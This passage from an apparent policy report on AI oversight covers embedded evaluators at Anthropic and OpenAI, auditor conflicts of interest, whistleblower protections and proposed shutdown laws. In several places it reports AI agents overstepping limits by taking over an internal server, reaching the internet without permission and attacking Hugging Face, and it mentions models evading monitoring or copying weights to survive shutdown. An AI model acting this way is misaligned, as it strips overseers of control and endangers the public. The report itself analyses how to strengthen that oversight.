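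Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through an external connection, on the developer's terms. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face attack increased pressure for better access. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-like access in September, and both companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

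Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

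In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research examines whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them.
- METR assesses alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
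- Goodfire analyses the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo's terms are among the best documented. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) said that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and could explain publicly what limits they faced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

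If an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test, but Apollo can't find proof in the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would at least alert a careful reader. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company considerable influence over the kind of evidence that would be most useful against it.

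| | Illinois audit, from 2028 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer, within the law's rules on independence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | The legislature | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and Apollo, by agreement |
| Who controls redactions | The developer, on grounds listed in the law | Anthropic, on narrow grounds | OpenAI may request them for confidential information |
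| Who publishes | The developer | METR | Apollo |
| Penalty for refusing access | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None, unless a safety framework promised it | None, unless a safety framework promised it |

The voluntary arrangements are better than the Illinois audit in some respects. METR and Apollo publish their own reports and can object to redactions, whereas the Illinois law leaves publication to the developer and gives the auditor no right to object. METR and Apollo can also look for problems that no rule covers. But a developer can decline to renew a contract once the findings become uncomfortable, and no law requires METR or Apollo to answer a particular question about compliance.

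Neither system requires the assessor to go to the authorities. The Illinois auditor reports to the developer, which passes a redacted version to the state. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors take serious concerns first to a senior employee and then to the company's board. As these assessments mature, Charnock and colleagues would also have assessors go to a government body when the company's own governance has failed. This process seems too slow for an emergency. If an assessor finds that agents have taken over a server, as they did at OpenAI in June, the authorities may need to know that week.

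Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving members of the assessors' teams in many cases and deciding which employees the assessors could speak to. It also noted that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz considered the four assessors credible and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but he agreed that the terms fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

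Both are right, but the most important weakness may be that the company decides what the assessors examine. Goyal and colleagues point out that in the July investigation at OpenAI, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved in the attack. Even an assessor with excellent access to one training run can't tell whether the developer skipped a test in another.

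### When the developer chooses and pays

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. The Illinois law bans the crudest forms of this conflict, shared ownership and fees that depend on the result. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

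Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from one developer and thinks a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. Writing the report would then cost it $600,000 in expected profit next year alone. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that leaves out a violation faces none. It might still be sued or lose its reputation, but only if somebody discovers the omission.

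Money isn't the only source of this pressure. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. METR's investigators took no payment for their work at OpenAI in the summer, but an organisation that exists to study frontier models can't do much without access to them, and only a few companies can provide it.

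Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The experiment in Gujarat gives good reason to take this seriously, because auditors there reported far more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them. An expert panel appointed by California's governor has suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

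Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and the best candidates are often its former employees or researchers who have worked closely with it. A strict waiting period to ensure independence would exclude many of them, and an auditor without such ties might be easier to fool. Mixed teams could help, with one member who knows the developer's systems and others who have never depended on it.

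### Secrets, legal risk and cost

Developers have reasonable grounds for wanting some control over publication. An assessor with broad access will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and information that is valuable to a competitor can also be essential to judging a risk. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that this overlap led to disputes over redactions and that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication. A full account of how a model evaded its monitoring might also help someone else do the same.

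Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors in advance, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take off the premises. On-site work is often safer than sending sensitive files to an outside office. But if these precautions stop an auditor from copying logs or taking proper notes, the auditor will struggle to defend its conclusions a year later, when the developer disputes them and the relevant staff have left.

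Developers also worry that an assessment will uncover misconduct and create evidence for a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI makes that worry more realistic. Illinois exempts any full audit reports and auditors' working papers that the state receives from its public records law, so journalists can't use that law to get them. But it doesn't give developers immunity from penalties for what an auditor finds, or promise lower penalties if they promptly correct a violation.

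Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. Assessors take up engineers' time, and Charnock and colleagues propose standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden. Even if a thorough audit cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion. It would be 2% for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, so cost is a more serious objection there. Waiting for an auditor before releasing a model could cost a developer more than the audit fee, but the Illinois audit is annual and doesn't hold up releases. This is cheaper for developers, but the public may learn about a skipped test only after the model has been in use for months.

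## Reports from employees

The engineers who should have run a test know at the time that it was missed, while an auditor who arrives ten months later has to work out what happened from logs. The engineers may be the only people who ever know, because the finished model shows no sign of a skipped test or an invented score. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software used to cheat on emissions tests for years before outside researchers tested the cars on the road.

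Insiders add more to the detection probability when more of them know about a violation and each is more likely to report it. Suppose ten people know that a developer skipped a test, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authority. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does. If only three people know, the chance is 14%. If the authority can prove half of the violations reported to it, ten insiders give a detection probability of 20%. That is more than enough to deter the developer in the earlier example that saved $20 million and faced a $1.5 billion fine, but too low to deter the one that gained $500 million from an early release, which would require catching one violation in three. The true figure is probably lower than 20%, because colleagues fear the same managers and notice when nobody else objects.

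An employee also has to know that there is a rule. An engineer may notice that nobody ran a biology test but not know that the company had promised one in its safety framework. The employee then needs somewhere to send the report and some confidence that they won't lose their job for it. Finally, the authority has to be able to act on the report, and a tip is most useful to officials who can demand documents. When California subpoenaed OpenAI, it was looking for the dates of incidents, which an employee could have provided.

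### Thirty people who spoke up

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns in past cases to advise governments on setting up such an office. They picked 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the likely motives. They gave a range or a minimum where the sources left some cases unclear.

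| Pattern | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their careers | 43–57% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |

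At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years, which would be too long for a violation involving a frontier model.

Everyone in the sample reported misconduct, so the figures can't show what kept other people quiet. At least 43% of these whistleblowers feared retaliation. Among colleagues who stayed silent, the share might be 90%, or it might be the same 43%, in which case fear would explain very little about who reports. The figures also can't show how much moral motives matter, since many silent colleagues may also have thought the conduct was wrong. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about people who stayed silent, but found the information too sparse to publish.

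The sample also favours famous cases that ended in a successful report. This probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, since anonymous sources seldom become well known. The finding about moral motives has better support. An earlier study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives, even though they had filed lawsuits that could pay them a share of the proceeds.

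Beri and Baker make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the resulting penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation by employers, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
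6. Secure the office's computers so that nobody can steal whistleblowers' identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider a separate body to advise people who are unsure whether to report.

The data fairly directly support a ban on retaliation, given how often it happened. The case for rewards has to rest on other research, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them.

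### Paying for tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers for more than a decade. If someone volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC awards them 10–30% of the money it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. It reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Reducing an award rather than refusing it makes sense because the engineer who faked a test result may be the best witness to it.

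SEC whistleblower payouts vary a lot from year to year, so an employee deciding whether to risk a career by reporting can't count on being paid. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the 2025 total was the lowest since 2017 and that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the next three months. Wang's (2026) *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* reports that by August the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people in fiscal 2026. Contrary to the title, those figures give an average of about $3.5 million, up from $1.3 million the year before.

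The main criticism of rewards is that they attract false and worthless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and about 12,000 of them came from just two people. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm unless they lead to penalties. If that happened often, companies would expect fines whether or not they obeyed the law, so they would have less reason to obey it. The office therefore needs enough staff to sort good tips from bad. Critics say the SEC has too few, with 30 to 50. An AI office would presumably get far fewer tips because there are so few developers, but it would need experts to judge them.

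Another worry is that rewards lead people who would have reported on principle to think about the money instead. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found conflicting evidence on this, but also found that rewards make people more likely to report overall. That seems enough to justify trying rewards.

Neither SB 53 nor the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers offers a reward, and a percentage of California's penalties would be small. A 10–30% share of the maximum $1 million fine is $100,000 to $300,000, and under the SEC's threshold, a single $1 million penalty would earn the whistleblower nothing. An employee can stand to lose much more. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*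 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If the EU fined a developer $100 million and paid out the same percentages, the whistleblower would get $10–30 million. Rewards of this kind therefore depend as much on the second recommendation, large penalties, as on the first.

### Who may report what

SB 53 protects any "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Other employees can rely on an older California law, which protects only reports of legal violations.

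Any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke SB 53 may tell the government. For reports of danger, however, the law's final wording excluded thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as San Francisco Public Press reported. Those staff may not know that they can still report violations, because SB 53 requires developers to notify only covered employees of their rights.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may have to settle the question, but an employee has to decide whether to report before then.

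SB 53 makes it easier for the employees it covers to win a retaliation lawsuit. An employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of a lawsuit.

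The EU's AI Office opened a channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can submit documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers may all use it, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). For the first eight months, secrecy was the main safeguard. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people from retaliation, has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains.

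American federal law has no equivalent for AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would ban retaliation against people who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". A worker who won a case would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

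Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed the bill as pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June he had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft from two House members, described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, combines whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on model development. If the override covered SB 53, a California employee could lose the state rules that make a skipped test reportable, unless federal rules replaced them.

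### A contractor and a missing test

Suppose a large developer in California promises in its framework to test every model for dangerous knowledge of biology halfway through training. A contractor who helps with the tests discovers that nobody ran the biology test on a model now on sale in America and Europe.

| | Is the missing test a violation? | Does the law protect the contractor? | Where could the report go? |
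|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | The attorney general, but without protection |
| EU | Probably, because the AI Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk | Probably for work in the EU, doubtful for work in California | The AI Office's anonymous inbox |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Only if it amounts to ignoring a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if the contractor reasonably believed that it did | A regulator, the police, Congress or a manager at the developer |

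In California, a contractor who finds a clear violation can be dismissed for reporting it, while an employee could safely report the same thing. Early versions of SB 53 covered contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This is a serious omission because developers often hire contractors to run safety tests. A contractor could ask an employee to report the violation, but then both would need the courage to speak up.

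The European channel may be the contractor's best option, even if the contractor is in California. But if only three people know about the missing test, the developer may guess who told the AI Office as soon as the Office asks about it. A contractor might also have a claim to SEC whistleblower protection, for example if the developer had misled investors about its testing. AIWI, a group that helps AI insiders find lawyers, recommends getting legal advice before reporting.

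The federal bill would cover the contractor but might not cover what the contractor reported. Breaking a promise in a safety framework violates California law, not federal law, so the contractor would have to point to a substantial and specific danger. The missing test was the best way to find out whether such a danger existed.

### When the danger is legal

If the framework never mentioned a biology test, skipping it would break no promise and so wouldn't violate SB 53. The contractor and most of the developer's employees would then lose their protection. A covered employee could still report a catastrophic risk, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the harm could pass SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, which is very hard to estimate for a model nobody has tested. So a developer that promises less in its framework also reduces what its staff can safely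 report.

New York's law is broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of significant harm to even one person.

In late May, before the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents had reached the internet without permission. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who had warned the government about such a danger might have had no protection, because the laws that cover private companies mostly deal with specific kinds of wrongdoing. Officials later decided that even the attack didn't require a report under SB 53, so an employee in June could hardly have been confident that the risk met the legal definition of catastrophic.

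Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that companies wanted narrow protection because they feared for their trade secrets and expected some staff to abuse a broader right. Limiting protection to the employees closest to the risks may also make reports better informed. But SB 53 already keeps covered employees' reports out of public records, and legislators could do the same for other employees' reports. The federal bill's standard also has a precedent, since the law has long protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger".

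Even if employees are better protected, officials may not be able to act on their reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law. A developer could therefore carry on after an employee reports a real danger.

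## Proposals for binding standards and licensed verifiers

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report recommends that the state write safety standards for frontier developers, license the organisations that check them, and be able to shut down a dangerous model even if its developer has broken no law. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create a national system with some of the same features and override much of the existing state law. Neither the report's recommendations nor the bill had become law by early December 2026.

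### California's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report two months earlier. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the agency to consider whether large developers should have outside verifiers on their premises, whether verifiers should check the documents that SB 53 requires, whether frontier models need a "kill switch", and which losses of control developers should have to report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of these measures, including the kill switch, were in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

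Under SB 53 a developer chooses its own tests, so it can commit to an easy test or to none. The report proposes that the state set minimum standards that apply during training as well as at release. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes these as standards for "all AI companies", but other accounts of the report limit them to large frontier developers.

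Private bodies called independent verification organisations would do most of the checking. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these verifiers would need a licence, turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. In Illinois, by contrast, developers will be able to redact audit reports before officials receive them.

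Rob Wiblin supports the report in the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* and points out that the burden of proof would fall on the developer. If a developer couldn't show that it was complying, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of any further model development. This would help a lot with skipped tests, because a missing log would count against the developer. The system would be less strict than prior approval, because a developer could start training without asking permission.

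The report also proposes requiring developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and cutting the deadline for most reports from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face and around the time OpenAI resumed the tests.

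A newer concern is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. But a developer could try to stay under the cap by relabelling its work. If AI agents doing research used 20% of its chips, and it classified half of that work as product testing, it would report 10%. Wiblin warns that the law will need a definition of AI research that companies can't evade like this. Someone would also have to check the reports against records of what the chips did, which a verifier inside the company could do much more easily than an official in Sacramento.

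### What California has already enacted

Newsom signed two related laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a state system to certify independent verification organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first such framework in the nation in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom issued an executive order requiring the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to carry out its main duties under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027.

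These laws regulate auditors, but California still needs a law that requires audits of frontier developers. According to the California State Senate, a 2025 version of AB 1405 applied only to audits that another state law required, and SB 53 does not require any audits.

| Subject | California law in December 2026 | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a minimum |
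| Outside checks | The state regulates verifiers and auditors, but SB 53 doesn't make developers hire any | Every large developer has a licensed verifier |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, mostly only if someone is hurt | Within 48 hours for most incidents, including any loss of control |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for contractors and former employees too |
| Computing used to automate AI research | No disclosure | Quarterly reports and a possible cap |
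| Emergencies | No power to shut down a model | Immediate shutdown orders |

The protection for contractors would close one of the clearest gaps in SB 53. The contractor in the earlier example, who found that nobody had run a biology test, could report it to the state and keep the right to sue over a dismissal.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each higher tier also takes on the duties of the one below. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

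| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report on risks from internal use |
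| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The federal bill improves on California's law by counting spending as well as revenue. The start-up in the earlier example had rich investors but only $100 million in revenue, so it would fall below California's $500 million threshold. The federal bill would count it as large once it had spent $1 billion. But a company that had spent billions and sold nothing would stay in the bill's lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit.

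The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations in 2029 might be more dangerous than the models the bill covers today.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes any loss of control and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. That should make it harder for a company to postpone a report by saying it is still investigating. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer might argue that an agent that unexpectedly got onto the internet was never out of control.

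Under the federal bill, the maximum fine for most violations is $1 million, as in California, but each day a violation continues counts separately. A developer that refuses to hire an auditor would therefore risk up to $365 million in the first year, compared with $1 million in Illinois.

The daily count applies less clearly to a skipped test. If an auditor found the omission 300 days later, the government could argue that the violation had continued throughout and ask for $300 million. The developer would reply that it missed one test on one day and owes at most $1 million. If skipping the test saved $20 million, a $300 million fine would deter the developer once the probability of detection exceeded 6.7%, but a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

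### Audits and licensed verifiers

The bill's annual audit is nearly identical to the one in Illinois, but the bill is inconsistent about how much of the audit report the government sees. One clause gives officials a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself is adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to tell both within seven days. It would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Illinois auditor has no such duty to alert the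 authorities.

The verifier would apply a loose standard, because the bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model were expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would pass. The Under Secretary could require more demanding assessments through regulations, but developers could cite the bill's definition to argue against them.

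A developer that receives a bad report has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then gives its opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary would write the rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so what developers had to fix would depend largely on who held that office.

The bill also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but it doesn't protect employees from retaliation. An engineer who knew about a skipped test could use this channel only if the skipped test had led to an incident, and would have to rely on another law for protection.

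### Shutting down a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask the Secretary for a hearing, but no court could block a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

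Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day. That is less than two hours of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year, so the other sanctions matter more. A court could order the developer to comply, and anyone who deliberately broke the order could spend up to ten years in prison.

California's version would also take effect immediately, but the developer could immediately ask a court to suspend the order. UA.News adds that the state would have to use the least restrictive effective measure and lift the order once the danger had passed. Every developer would need a tested shutdown plan. According to Wiblin, this would involve looking for ways a shutdown might fail, such as the model having copied its weights elsewhere.

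A legislature could instead require officials to persuade a judge before they block a model. This would protect developers from mistaken orders. At the earlier figure of $500 million for a month's lead over competitors, a mistaken 45-day order would cost a developer about $750 million. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days, and a judge might need longer than that to understand the evidence. For real emergencies, it seems better to let officials act first and to review their orders soon afterwards. California's plan provides that review sooner than the federal bill does.

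The two plans also differ in what counts as an emergency. The federal bill uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53. When OpenAI's agents took over a server in June, officials would have struggled to show a risk that large. California's plan would also allow an order where compelling evidence pointed to a serious risk of losing human control. That standard fits the June events better, but the state could have acted only if somebody had told it about them.

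### The override of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and assessments, or report incidents. It would therefore displace most of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit requirement, unless a court decided that obligations already in force were not "new". States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, so Bonta's claims against OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law would probably survive.

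The three areas covered by the override don't explicitly include emergency shutdowns or limits on the use of AI in AI research. On a literal reading, California could impose both, although it couldn't require an outside verifier to check a developer's shutdown plan. Developers would surely contest that reading in court.

In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue for the federal penalties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. California would keep a role in enforcement but lose the power to set a higher standard for disclosures and audits.

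### What the federal government can do now

The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 relies on developers' cooperation. According to TechTarget, developers of covered models can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government uses a classified process to determine which models are covered, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore fall outside the order.

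Agencies couldn't make this access compulsory on their own, because the order forbids them to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products, according to Defense One (2026). TechTarget describes the arrangement as "voluntary on paper", since companies with government contracts may have to take part. That may bring in most of the leading developers, but it doesn't give the government the right to see training logs or to penalize developers who withhold them.

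The American government has other ways to restrict a model, such as the export control orders that kept the EU waiting months to test Anthropic's Mythos. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government used export controls substantially for that reason, the developer could ask a court to stop it. The Act would not affect export controls imposed for other reasons, such as espionage.

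This clause would give developers more certainty and protect them from officials who invoke a vague danger to punish a company they dislike. It would also mean that if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act, no other part of the federal government could step in on the same grounds without a new law.

### One skipped test under each system

A hypothetical developer must test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology on 1 March, halfway through training, and plans to release it on 1 September. A state standard requires the test under California's plan, and the developer's own framework requires it under the FRONTIER Act. The developer skips the test.

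| System | Who could notice, and when | Who must be told | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 federal order | Probably nobody outside the company | Nobody | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | The annual auditor, up to a year later | The developer, then federal officials within 30 days | A fine of up to $1 million, perhaps for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | A licensed verifier, perhaps within weeks | The Under Secretary and the developer, in the next six-monthly report | The same fine, and possibly a referral to the attorney general |
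| California's recommendations | A licensed verifier, perhaps within days | State regulators, without redactions | A court order that makes further development depend on proof of compliance |

Under the June order, the government might examine the finished model in August. Its tests could reveal dangerous abilities, but not the skipped test.

A large developer's auditor might arrive the following January, four months after release. The audit could still lead to a fine, but people would have been using an untested model in the meantime.

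A very large developer's verifier could notice the gap much earlier because it monitors the company continuously. But it might not have to tell officials before its next report, which could be due in September. The seven-day deadline would apply only if the verifier thought the missing test invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and one missing test out of 20 might not.

California's plan does best here, provided the verifier follows the run closely. If the verifier noticed the gap in March, the developer could run the test on a saved checkpoint long before release, and the public would get the protection the rule was meant to provide. The threat of a court order could also deter the developer more than a fine would. If a court held up its work for two months, and each month's lead was worth $500 million, the developer would lose $1 billion. The threat of that loss would deter it from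 breaking the rule to save $20 million once the probability of detection exceeded 2%, and from breaking it to gain $500 million once that probability exceeded 50%.

An emergency order would be the wrong response to a skipped test under either plan, because officials would need evidence of imminent danger, which the test was supposed to produce. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, as California's report proposes.

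### Finding enough good verifiers

Both plans depend on an industry that barely exists. Wiblin, who wants California to go further, accepts that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth. The FRONTIER Act eases the shortage by requiring licensed verifiers only for very large developers and letting verifiers subcontract specialised work. It also delays the requirement until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. But the bill sets no deadline for that first licence, so the requirement would never take effect if the Under Secretary rejected every applicant.

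A government could review models itself, as the EU's AI Office can, instead of using private verifiers. Its reviewers wouldn't depend on developers for contracts, but it would have to hire from the same small group of experts, usually at lower salaries. Private verifiers can probably grow faster, so it seems sensible to have them do most of the work and a smaller team of officials check it.

That second check matters because the developer would still hire its verifier under the federal bill. A licence changes the verifier's incentives somewhat. In the earlier example, writing a critical report cost an auditor $600,000 in expected profit. An auditor with five clients, each worth $2 million a year, would lose $10 million a year if it lost its licence. Keeping quiet would then be the worse choice if it raised the chance of losing the licence by more than six percentage points.

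The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier had approved models with inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a remedy. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to see whether it produced the same findings, much as the colleges in Gujarat re-measured the auditors' readings. Without regular checks like this, a verifier might put the risk of losing its licence well below six percentage points. A government with only three licensed verifiers might also hesitate to revoke a licence.

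The bill weakens another incentive by protecting verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would accept this work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a verifier that was merely careless would not be liable for damages, which makes the government's own checks even more important.

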